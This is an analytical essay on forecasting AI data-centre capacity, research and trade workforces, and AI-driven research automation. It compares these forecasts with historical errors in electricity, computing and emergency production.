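A 5 GW ceiling could be consistent with half of the projects being late if the late ones were the largest. The 70 projects on time would then average 71 MW and the 70 late ones 157 MW. But Olivia Wang of Sightline told Axios that more capacity was on track to open in 2026 than in 2025, when nearly 6 GW opened. That is impossible under a 5 GW ceiling, so either some builders work much faster than the typical 12 months or Sightline had not found all the construction.

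Most late projects open eventually. Sightline found only nine cancellations, and Wang said the worst delays were among smaller and newer developers. A project that slips from 2026 usually adds to the total for 2027, so a forecaster who removes it from 2026 should add it to a later year.

### Why Patel's figure is four times higher

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected the United States alone to add about 20 GW in 2026, four times what Sightline found under construction in the whole world. Part of the gap comes from what each counts. Patel gave one round number for the whole country, while Sightline's list covers only data centres larger than 50 MW that developers have announced since January 2024. The list therefore leaves out unannounced expansions.

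Power capacity also has two common definitions. IT power is what the servers and networking can draw, while facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database, covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power or 19.6 GW of facility power, so the total is 30 percent higher when measured as facility power.

Opening dates are ambiguous because large sites open in stages. Epoch AI's record of Colossus 2 shows no chips running in early September 2025, computing capacity equivalent to 280,000 H100s in mid-October, and twice that by April 2026. Analysts could date the opening to either year.

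These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, and chip sales suggest that Sightline's count is too low. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The world's AI compute tripled that year, so about 13 million of them were new. The largest sites of 2026 hold 0.8 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power. At that density, the chips sold in 2025 would need 11 to 17 GW, two to three times the capacity that Sightline says opened that year. Some of the chips had not been installed by the end of the year and others went into older buildings, but Sightline probably missed a good deal of new capacity.

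Nobody publishes an official count of completed data centres. The US government has issued a monthly list of power plants since 2015, but SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting* notes that data centres have no equivalent. SynMax sells its own satellite tracking, so it has an interest in saying this.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI data centre capacity opened in 2026. Its 96 sites account for about 46 percent of the world's working AI compute. If they account for the same share of the power, all AI data centres together have about 43 GW of facility power. Compute has been growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year while chips have become more efficient, so total power may have doubled during 2026. In that case, about 21 GW opened that year, with a range of 12 to 33 GW from the uncertainty in Epoch AI's coverage alone.

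The estimate is for the whole world, so Patel's 20 GW for the United States looks somewhat high for AI data centres alone, but it is much closer to the estimate than 5 GW is. The five sites with the most compute, all in the United States, added about 3 million H100-equivalents between the end of 2025 and late November 2026. Those additions took more than 2 GW of IT power, over 40 percent of the capacity Sightline found under construction worldwide. A ceiling based on a list of projects will be too low if the list is incomplete.

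### Counting cooling fans from space

Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by looking at the sites. Its researchers find data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then buy detailed images to follow construction. They can see when a builder clears the land and when it puts the roofs on. They have also compared the number of cars parked outside different buildings at Abilene to judge which were fully working.

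Size is harder to see than progress. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers estimate it from the cooling equipment, which usually stands on the roof or beside the building:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

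Permits often show what images can't, such as how many buildings the owner plans and how much backup power they will have. Finally, the researchers estimate the compute from the power and the type of chip the owner has been buying.

The method can produce large errors when the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

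Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and completion has a good chance. This rule leaves out most speculative projects and limits the forecasts to two or three years ahead. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the very large sites in the database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build. A site of that size due within the next year should therefore already be visible from above.

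### Checking the June forecasts

In June 2026, Epoch AI used the database to predict that no data centre would have meaningfully more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents on July 1. For sites that set a record, it gave an 80 percent chance that the true date was within three months of its estimate and the true size within a factor of 1.3. For other sites, it allowed six months and a factor of 1.5.

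The next table compares its main forecasts for 2026 with its estimates in late November. Two of the sites were not among the five largest in November, so each must have had fewer than the 637,000 H100-equivalents at the fifth largest.

| Site | Owner | Forecast size | Forecast date | Size in late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 820,000 | June 21 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1.1 million | July 1 | 1,112,000 |
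| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 1.0 million | October 1 | below 637,000 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1.0 million | November 1 | 1,019,000 |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | QTS | 990,000 | November 15 | below 637,000 |

Three of the five sites reached almost exactly the size Epoch AI had forecast. Abilene reached it within four weeks of the forecast date. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 may have been up to five months late, since the November figures don't show when they reached that size. The other two sites were behind schedule, although Cedar Rapids was only about two weeks late and both still had months left within Epoch AI's margin for dates. Together, the five sites had at least a tenth less compute than Epoch AI had expected.

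Estimates of a data centre's current capacity can be wrong, as can forecasts of its future capacity. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus already had 760,000 H100-equivalents. It must since have lowered that estimate or changed which buildings it counts. An error of that size is within its stated margin, but a forecaster who relied on the June figure would have started from too high a number.

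In May, Epoch AI estimated that Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, had 310,000 H100-equivalents and forecast no further growth there. By November, however, its estimate had more than doubled to 637,000. Google may have expanded the site unusually fast, or Epoch AI's May estimate may have been too low.

The matches in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because the forecasts and the later estimates come from the same researchers using the same methods. If their cooling model overstated a site's size in June, it probably still did in November. Colossus 2 is the best test of the size estimates, since SpaceX has disclosed the type and number of its chips.

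The main prediction had held for its first five months, and it differs sharply from an extrapolation of past growth. The record for compute at a single site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Extending that trend to July 2027 gives about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.0 million, while Epoch AI's count of actual sites gives only about 1.1 million. By the definitions used for population forecasts, the growth curve is a soft trend, and the absence of a larger site nearing completion is close to a hard one.

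AI compute can keep growing even if the record pauses, because companies can keep adding sites of a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents each. They can also link several campuses to train one model, although few have done so. Epoch AI expects the record to catch up with its trend around the end of 2027. Google's Goodnight site in Texas should reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, Cedar Rapids 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 3.7 million in January 2028. Cedar Rapids would need to grow more than fivefold in a year from its level in late November, when its first stage was already overdue.

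## Training researchers, engineers and electricians

Of all forecasts of AI inputs, those for trained people most resemble population forecasts, because most people who will finish a long course by 2030 have already started it. In the United States, people who received computer science doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the programme, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* from NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science and engineering. At that pace, the typical graduate of 2030 began in the autumn of 2024.

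| Path | Usual length | Recent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science bachelor's degree | 4 years | 32,266 degrees in 2025 |
| Computing master's degree | 1–2 years | about 27,500 degrees in 2025 |
| Computer science doctorate | 5.7 years | 1,351 degrees in 2025 |
| Electrician's apprenticeship | 4–5 years | about 80,000 job openings a year |
| Precision optician's apprenticeship (Germany) | 3.5 years | no separate count |

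The degree figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers departments that award doctorates and so leaves out many smaller colleges. The doctorate figure covers only the 63 departments that reported every year since 2020. The figure for electricians is a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection of job openings, most of which come from people leaving the trade.

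### Projecting graduates to 2030

Fewer students are enrolling in computing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that computing enrolment fell from a year earlier by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent in graduate programmes. The Center had already reported a 14.0 percent fall in graduate computing enrolment for fall 2025, which makes the combined graduate decline 23 percent over two years. Business Standard gives 27 percent for the same period. The Center compares only colleges that reported in every year, and a change in that group between its preliminary and final reports may explain the difference.

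Master's students probably account for most of the loss. Across all subjects, master's enrolment fell 3.7 percent in fall 2026, while doctoral enrolment fell only 0.5 percent. Michigan Public (2026) links the previous year's drop in computing enrolment partly to a decline in international students. That decline was concentrated in master's programmes and followed disruption to student visas and cuts in federal research money.

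These figures allow a rough projection, with different assumptions for each degree.

A projection of bachelor's degrees can assume that the class of 2028 will be as large as the class of 2025. The number of new computer science students fell 12.9 percent in fall 2025, which affects the class of 2029. For the class of 2030, the projection can assume that the number of new students fell by 12.4 percent, the same as total enrolment.

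The projection assumes that the number of master's degrees awarded in 2028 follows enrolment in fall 2026. The higher estimate uses the Clearinghouse's 23 percent drop. The lower one uses the Taulbee departments' 24.9 percent drop in 2025, followed by the national 10.4 percent drop, for a combined 33 percent. For later years, the range runs from a further 10 percent drop every year to a full recovery.

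The projection estimates doctorates from enrolment five years earlier. The 63 departments had about 8,060 doctoral students in 2020 and 10,056 in 2025. The doctorates they awarded in 2025 equalled 16.8 percent of their 2020 enrolment. That number of doctorates was unusually high, up 16 percent on 2024, and averaging the two years' awards lowers the rate to 15.6 percent. The projection applies both rates and assumes enrolment grew steadily between 2020 and 2025.

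| Degrees | 2025 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science bachelor's | 32,266 | 32,300 | 28,100 | 24,600 |
| Computing master's | about 27,500 | 18,500–21,200 | 16,600–27,500 | 15,000–27,500 |
| Computer science doctorates | 1,351 | 1,440–1,540 | 1,500–1,610 | 1,570–1,690 |

The number of new doctorates keeps rising until 2030 even though fewer students are starting. The Computing Research Association found that the number of new doctoral students in computer science fell 15 percent in 2025, and most of that class will graduate around 2031. At 55 leading research universities, doctoral admissions in all subjects also fell 15 percent in fall 2026, according to the Association of American Universities. If computer science matched that figure, the class of 2032 would be 28 percent smaller than if admissions had stayed at their 2024 level.

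Most people who will earn master's degrees in 2029 and 2030 haven't applied yet, so that part of the table depends on a forecast of how many will enroll. Even the bachelor's figures are uncertain, because students can change subject. At Carleton College in Minnesota, students choose a major by the end of their second year. MarketWatch (2026) reports that 73 of the college's seniors are majoring in computer science but only 34 of its juniors, who will graduate in 2028. The projection assumes no fall before 2029, so it would have missed this drop.

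### Where else researchers come from

The forecast number of graduates limits the research workforce only if employers cannot recruit anyone else, and migration alone makes that doubtful. Temporary visa holders earned 62 percent of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2023, according to ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank. If half of them left after graduating, American employers would lose 31 percent of the class, about twice the effect of the 15 percent fall in new students. Some of the graduates who left would join AI companies in other countries. A more welcoming immigration policy could bring foreign-trained researchers to the United States within months.

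The Association of American Universities found that international applications for doctorates fell 21 percent for fall 2026, while domestic applications rose 3 percent. Universities could replace some of the missing foreign students with Americans, but they admitted fewer students overall, so the number of applicants was not the only limit on enrollment.

Computer science also recruits heavily from other subjects. Only 41 percent of its 2024 doctoral graduates had a bachelor's degree in the field. AI companies hire from even more distant fields, such as physics, in which Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan trained. American universities awarded 58,131 doctorates in all subjects in 2024. If 1 percent of doctoral graduates in other subjects moved into AI, they would add about 570 people a year, equal to two-fifths of the doctorates from the 63 departments.

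Many new science and engineering doctorates may be looking for work. NCSES reports that the share with a definite job fell in every broad field of science and engineering between 2023 and 2024. It fell by six percentage points in the physical sciences and by six in mathematics and statistics, the two most obvious fields in which to look for AI researchers.

This reserve will shrink later if fewer people train in those subjects. The American Institute of Physics (2025) estimates in *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* that first-year enrolment fell 7 to 9 percent. Quinn (2026) reports a similar fall across science, engineering and health in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*. But employers can also recruit people who graduated years ago, who far outnumber new graduates.

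Higher pay brings researchers into industry faster than training does. According to the Computing Research Association, 61.4 percent of 2025 computer science PhD graduates whose jobs are known went into industry. If that share holds for all 1,351 graduates, it amounts to about 830 people. If better offers raised the share to 80 percent, industry would gain about 250 more from the same class. Universities would lose those people and might then train fewer students.

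### Graduates are plentiful, experienced people are not

Recent computing graduates are having trouble finding work, which suggests that AI companies are not short of graduates. In *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at around 7.1 percent. Philosophy and art history graduates were more likely to have jobs. This is partly because so many students enrolled in computing during the coding boom, and partly because AI now writes much of the code that beginners used to write.

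Pay is quite different at the top of the profession. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies make such large offers because these people have worked on the largest models, and few could have learned to do that elsewhere, since universities have far too little compute.

This kind of experience also has a lead time, but its length is hard to estimate. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is evidence that it can be short. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his researchers were mostly new graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. xAI also caught up with much older rivals within about two years of its founding, though it began by hiring experienced people from them. When one company hires an expert from another, the total number of experts stays the same, but the expert's new colleagues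 learn from them. A shortage of experience can therefore hold back one company for a year or two, but there is little sign that a shortage of graduates has held back the whole industry.

### AI as a substitute for researchers

In the 1980s, Drucker expected automation to reduce the number of manual workers a factory needed. In 2026, AI began to reduce the number of researchers needed to develop AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's Claude model led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from 1 percent in March according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. By August, Claude worked with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

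Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that divides research at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI can automate. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so they rated their own contribution. Small changes in what counts as "leading" the work could also change the result substantially, because much of the work that people still lead already involves Claude. The rise since March is harder to dismiss than the exact level.

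The percentage is not a count of researchers replaced. Suppose that the work Claude leads took no human time at all. The same staff could then do

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much work

The work Claude leads is like enlarging the research staff by a third in five months, when a doctorate takes nearly six years. People still supervise that work, so it saves less time than the calculation suggests. The calculation also leaves out the time Claude saves by helping with the rest. Some of the work may be extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, in which case Claude has added to the total without replacing anyone.

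About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, three times the number of doctoral students in the 63 departments, although an agent and a student are hardly equivalent. The company can add agents as fast as it can find chips to run them, so compute becomes the limit on research labour. How much the extra labour speeds up progress depends on how many experiments the research needs.

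OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. In September the company judged that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who began a doctorate in the autumn of 2026 would normally finish in 2032. Even if OpenAI is three years late, AI will already be able to do a large part of a researcher's job when that student graduates.

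The number of new graduates sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the research labour available. Companies may need more people to choose problems and check results, or fewer people altogether.

### Electricians, toolmakers and mirror makers

An AI agent can write code to train models, but it cannot pull cable through a building or wind a transformer. Electricians and toolmakers usually need four or five years of training, and AI has so far done little to replace their manual work. Most electricians who qualify in 2030 will have started training by 2026.

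The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians, most of whom don't work on data centres. About 6,000 people were building OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene in late 2025, or 5,000 per gigawatt. At that rate, the 20 GW that Patel expected the country to add in 2026 would need 100,000 workers. If a third of them were electricians, data centres would employ about 4 percent of the country's electricians. Builders can also lengthen the working week from 40 hours to 60, which gets up to 50 percent more work from a crew, at least until people tire. Factories can assemble some of the electrical equipment before it reaches the site.

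Shortages are more likely to be local. Abilene has only about 130,000 people, so a project that large has to attract workers from far away, and several such projects in one region would compete for the same crews.

In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 45 percent of construction firms said that a lack of workers had delayed their projects. The survey covers every kind of construction, and contractors have an interest in publicising the problem. Data centres can outbid most other projects for workers, which suggests that the delays fall mainly on schools, houses and offices. Sightline pointed to power, equipment and local opposition as reasons for late data centres.

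The chip industry's best-known example of a skilled labor shortage is TSMC's first fab in Arizona. In July 2023, the company postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to train local workers, and volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, within the year TSMC had originally promised. Bringing in a few experienced people removed much of the delay.

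No such reserve exists for the mirrors in EUV machines, because Carl Zeiss is the only company that makes them. It can hire opticians and physicists from elsewhere, but none will have finished an EUV mirror before. This small workforce comes closer than researchers or electricians to meeting all four conditions for a ceiling. Even so, it only limits how fast Zeiss can grow. ASML plans to build 30 percent more machines in 2027, so it presumably expects Zeiss to supply the mirrors, and Zeiss still has more than a year to train people for 2028.

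## Past forecasts that mistook soft trends for hard limits

The demographers who missed the baby boom treated a falling birth rate as if it were as certain as a count of living children. Forecasters of electricity and computing have since made the same mistake with growth rates. Others have made the reverse mistake of assuming that a scarce input would stay scarce. A few correctly said that a trend could not continue.

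### Planning for 7 percent a year

For most of the 25 years after the Second World War, American electricity consumption grew about 7 percent a year while prices fell, according to *Electric Utilities*, a government paper from the mid-1970s. At that rate, demand doubles every ten years. A nuclear plant could take most of a decade to license and build, so utilities had to order plants long before they knew whether customers would want the power. Most utilities extended the trend. They ignored economic growth and how customers respond to prices, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. One 1972 forecast put the country's generating capacity in 2000 at 1,500 GW, nearly half of it nuclear. Actual capacity that year was a little over 800 GW, with less than 100 GW of it nuclear.

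The growth in electricity demand had depended on cheap power. Between 1970 and 1982, electricity prices rose about 4 percent a year faster than inflation, and the economy also slowed. Demand growth fell from 7.1 percent a year between 1960 and 1972 to 2.6 percent a year between 1973 and 1982. A utility that extended the old rate from 1973 would have expected demand to rise 85 percent in nine years. Demand rose 26 percent, so the forecast would have been 47 percent too high.

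By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. By 1983 they had cancelled more than 100, which made up about 45 percent of the 246 GW of nuclear plants they had ever ordered. They had already spent almost $10 billion at 26 of the abandoned sites. The Washington Public Power Supply System, which had planned to build five reactors, announced in July 1983 that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) attributes the default partly to a wrong demand forecast and reports that the bonds lost nearly 90 percent of their value.

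Long lead times made the error more expensive because plants begun before the slowdown kept opening. Generating capacity still grew by almost 50 percent between 1973 and 1982. The reserve margin, the amount by which capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from 21 percent to a high of 37 percent. In the mid-1970s, after utilities had cancelled or postponed about 65 percent of their planned nuclear capacity and 40 percent of their other planned capacity, Time magazine had warned that blackouts could follow once demand recovered.

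The utilities knew how long it took to build a plant, but nothing in 1972 committed their customers to buying twice as much electricity ten years later. Customers could turn to insulation, better appliances and other fuels instead. The number of reactors on order was a valid ceiling on supply, but it would also have failed as a forecast because so many of the reactors never opened.

### Half the grid for computers

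In May 1999, near the height of the dot-com boom, Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* titled "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". They estimated that the Internet used 8 percent of American electricity and all computing used 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to expect computing's share to reach half within ten years. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins 1999) reprints the article and the long email argument it started.

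Huber and Mills assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. Using a survey which found that people were online 12 hours a week, they concluded that each computer used about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Their own assumptions give only 624. Jonathan Koomey of Berkeley Lab and his colleagues thought 200 watts more realistic, which gives 125 kilowatt-hours, an eighth of the published figure. Mills had also assumed that every router drew 1,000 watts, but measurements showed that the vast majority drew 40 or less.

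In *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, Koomey (2000) estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3 percent of the nation's electricity, rather than 13 percent. He also noted that national electricity sales had grown 2.6 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1 percent a year since then, even though the Internet had spread rapidly and the economy had grown faster.

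Mills replied that official statistics missed most of the equipment because they put everything except PCs in a category called "other", which used more electricity in commercial buildings than anything except lighting. Koomey answered that just under two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction unrelated to computers. Mills had written his report for the Greening Earth Society, a group sponsored by coal interests, but the measurements show that the report was wrong regardless of who funded it.

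In *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) calculated what Huber and Mills's forecast would have required. If total electricity use grew 3.5 percent a year for 11 years, it would rise by 46 percent. For computing to go from 13 percent of the total to half, its own use would have to grow to more than five and a half times its starting level, and all other uses would have to shrink by more than 15 percent. Huber and Mills gave no reason for other uses to shrink while the economy was growing. Starting from Koomey's 3 percent, computing would have to use 24 times as much electricity, which means growth of 34 percent a year.

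Huber and Mills assumed that electricity use would keep pace with spending on computers. They knew that chips were becoming more efficient but thought demand would grow faster. Yet their own article cited an industry forecast that, in about a decade, the best chips would have 67 times as many transistors and run 4.5 times as fast while drawing less than twice the power. Buyers got more computing from better hardware instead of more electricity. In 2024, 25 years after the article, all computing used about 6 percent of the world's electricity, according to *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026).

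The claim influenced at least one generator manufacturer and analysts at five investment banks. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins 2025) also links it to the construction of hundreds of unneeded power plants. That probably overstates the article's influence, because the opening of wholesale markets had already started the turbine boom.

Berkeley Lab later made the opposite error. In 2016 it projected that American data centres would use about 73 billion kilowatt-hours in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. By 2023 they used about 176 billion. Efficiency gains had kept consumption nearly flat for years, and the lab expected that to continue, but then companies began installing large numbers of AI chips.

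### How accurate are load forecasts?

Utilities corrected their forecasts slowly after 1973. Each year, an industry body asked them how fast they expected demand to grow over the next ten years. NREL, a US government laboratory, published the answers.

| Year of forecast | Expected growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% |
| 1979 | 4.7% |
| 1981 | 3.4% |
| 1983 | 2.8% |
| 1985 | 2.2% |
| 1989 | 1.9% |
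| 1992 | 2.0% |

In 1977, four years after growth had slowed, utilities still forecast growth at more than twice the actual rate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, attributes this to "assumption drag", the failure to bring new information into a forecast. By 1985 the utilities had slightly overcorrected. They forecast growth of 2.2 percent a year, but sales grew 2.6 percent a year over the next decade, which left the forecast about 4 percent too low after ten years.

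*Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared the plans of 12 western US utilities with what happened up to 2014. All but one overestimated the growth of energy use, and eight of the 11 that forecast peak demand overestimated that too. The utilities with the highest forecasts had the lowest actual growth. They lowered their forecasts in later plans, but not by enough, because most expected the economy to recover quickly from the 2008–09 recession.

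These 12 errors are not fully independent, since the same recession hit every utility. More complex models were somewhat more accurate than simple ones. Utilities with many industrial customers had larger errors, perhaps because a single factory can open or close without warning. A data centre is an even larger customer, so current forecasts may have large errors for the same reason.

Grid Strategies' *Hard numbers and projections of data center impacts on power loads* (2025) reports that utilities' five-year forecast of growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW to 166 GW in three years. Forecasts for data centres alone also vary widely. *Information is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) cites a Berkeley Lab projection that data centres will use between 6.7 and 12 percent of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 percent. Lovins collects other estimates in which the highest is two to seven times the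 lowest. The history of overestimates gives reason to doubt the highest figures, though Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast suggests that not every error will be in that direction.

### How accurate are construction schedules?

Utilities also overestimated how much they would build. Their 1972 forecasts of construction were 25 percent too high for the second half of the 1970s and 60 percent too high for the first half of the 1980s. In 1977 they forecast about 655 GW of capacity for the summer of 1982, 13 percent more than the 580 GW they actually had. These errors reflect both late and cancelled projects, and many of the cancellations were sensible responses to weak demand.

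The broadest evidence on delays and overspending comes from the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, who has collected records of more than 16,000 large projects of many kinds. Only 8.5 percent finished on budget and on time. Average cost overruns were about 120 percent for nuclear plants, 16 percent for fossil-fuel plants, 8 percent for transmission lines and 1 percent for solar farms. Builders seem to keep closest to their plans when they repeat a simple unit many times.

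Data centres should be fairly predictable compared with large projects in general. Sightline found that 26 percent of them were delayed in 2025, which is a much better record, although the figure doesn't count overspending. Forecasters should still expect some delay in any project under construction, and more in the first of its kind.

### A trend too steep to last

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI reported that the compute used for the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. This measurement was striking enough that others projected the trend forward. Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's research centre CSET, did so in *AI and Compute* to show that the growth had to end.

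Lohn and Musser started from the price of renting Google's AI chips. A training run on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, about $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP by June 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already.

They were right. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The notation 2e25 means 2 followed by 25 zeros. The table compares the trend with estimates for actual models. The figures for GPT-4 and the 2024 models come from *Slowdown After 2028*.

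| Date | Trend | Actual large runs | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 1.7e24 | 3.1e23 (GPT-3) | 5.5 times |
| End of 2022 | 1.0e27 | 2e25 (GPT-4) | 50 times |
| End of 2024 | 1.3e29 | 3e26 (Grok 3, GPT-4.5) | about 440 times |

Lohn and Musser could be confident because the trend was so steep. If they had underestimated what the world could afford by some factor, the date of the break would have moved by

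3.4 months × log2(factor)

The paper forecast that the cost of a training run would pass the size of the US economy in June 2026. A tenfold error would have moved that date by only 11 months. The paper also calculated that if the price of compute halved every two years, the date would move to May 2027. It then counted the AI chips reaching data centres, and found that by the end of 2025 a single training run would need all of them for three years. A tenfold error in that count would again have added about a year.

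Slower trends are much harder to rule out this way. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if an estimated ceiling is off by a factor of ten, the date when sales would reach it moves two and a half years.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would replace the trend. They expected compute to keep growing but thought progress would have to rely much more on better algorithms and specialized applications. The largest training runs still grew about 4.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to the models of late 2024. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported signs that demand for the largest models was slowing. But the computing capacity used for AI in the United States more than tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, according to the Bank of Canada's *Measuring the AI Economy*.

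The limits behind Lohn and Musser's pessimism turned out to be less firm than their arithmetic. They described traffic between chips as arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could split training across many more processors. Their largest example used 4,480 chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000, and developers used around 100,000 for the models of 2024. Lohn and Musser also thought chipmakers had nearly exhausted the gains from less precise arithmetic, but developers later adopted 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the work a chip can do for the same power. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13 billion on training one model. Companies haven't needed to spend that much on a single run, but by 2026 they were building systems that cost more.

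So the trend broke as forecast, but compute kept growing faster than most industries ever do. Using the same argument to predict a general slowdown would have been wrong, because money, better hardware and better engineering eased every limit on the list. Edelman and Ho instead based their 2025 forecast of a slowdown on construction times, which may be harder to shorten.

### Ships and vaccines in an emergency

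Emergencies are a good test of whether money can shorten a lead time, because governments will pay for speed and accept waste. During the Second World War, American shipyards built 2,710 cargo ships of a standard design, the Liberty ship. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days to build in 1941. By 1943, yards typically took about six weeks. One yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, although that was a publicity stunt with many parts prepared in advance.

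The yards saved time by welding together large sections built elsewhere, instead of riveting each ship plate by plate on the slipway. The *Patrick Henry* occupied its slipway for 150 days, a rate of 2.4 ships a year. At six weeks each, the same slipway could launch at least 8.7 a year. A planner who took the first ship's time on the slipway as fixed would therefore have underestimated each slipway's output more than threefold, even before counting the new yards that the government paid for. The faster method had a drawback, as some of the welded hulls cracked.

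Part of the improvement came from practice, so the time it takes to build the first unit of a new design is a poor guide to how long the hundredth will take. xAI's first data centre took 122 days to come online, and its second took 91. Practice is likely to shorten build times less for chip factories, because each new generation changes the process and the machines.

Forecasts for Covid vaccines are a more mixed case. In early March 2020, Anthony Fauci, the head of the US institute for infectious diseases, said that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half. Many scientists considered this optimistic, because the fastest vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken four years. The US regulator authorized the first Covid vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 11, 2020, nine months after Fauci's estimate.

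Developers overlapped stages they would normally have run one after another, and governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Scientists had also studied related viruses and the new vaccine technology for years, so some of the work was already under way. The lead time again failed the condition that money cannot shorten it.

Two parts of the process proved harder to speed up. The regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose, a wait that more money could not shorten. Production also took longer than planned, and Pfizer halved its target for 2020 from 100 million doses to 50 million. American states did not open vaccination to all adults until April 2021, 13 months after Fauci spoke. His forecast was too pessimistic about the first authorized vaccine but about right for general supply.

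### From packaging to power to chips

In 2023, the most widely discussed shortage in AI was of capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors with their memory. That September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could not meet all its customers' needs and that he expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. Nearly three years later, his successor, C.C. Wei, was still telling investors that packaging limited the growth of TSMC's customers.

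Yet sales of AI computing power in the third quarter of 2024 were about 3.5 times as high as a year earlier. A forecast that treated 2023 packaging capacity as a ceiling for 2024 would have been badly wrong, because TSMC could add packaging lines much faster than it could build a chip factory. Liu's forecast failed because demand grew even faster than supply, so the shortage continued despite much higher output.

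In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four possible constraints would allow by 2030. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power for a single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power for data centres spread across the US | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
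| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays as signals pass through the model and between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first of these constraints to take effect, followed by chips. In its central estimate, the total power capacity of American data centres would grow 15 percent a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might have a third of that, or 10 GW, and use 8 GW for a single training run.

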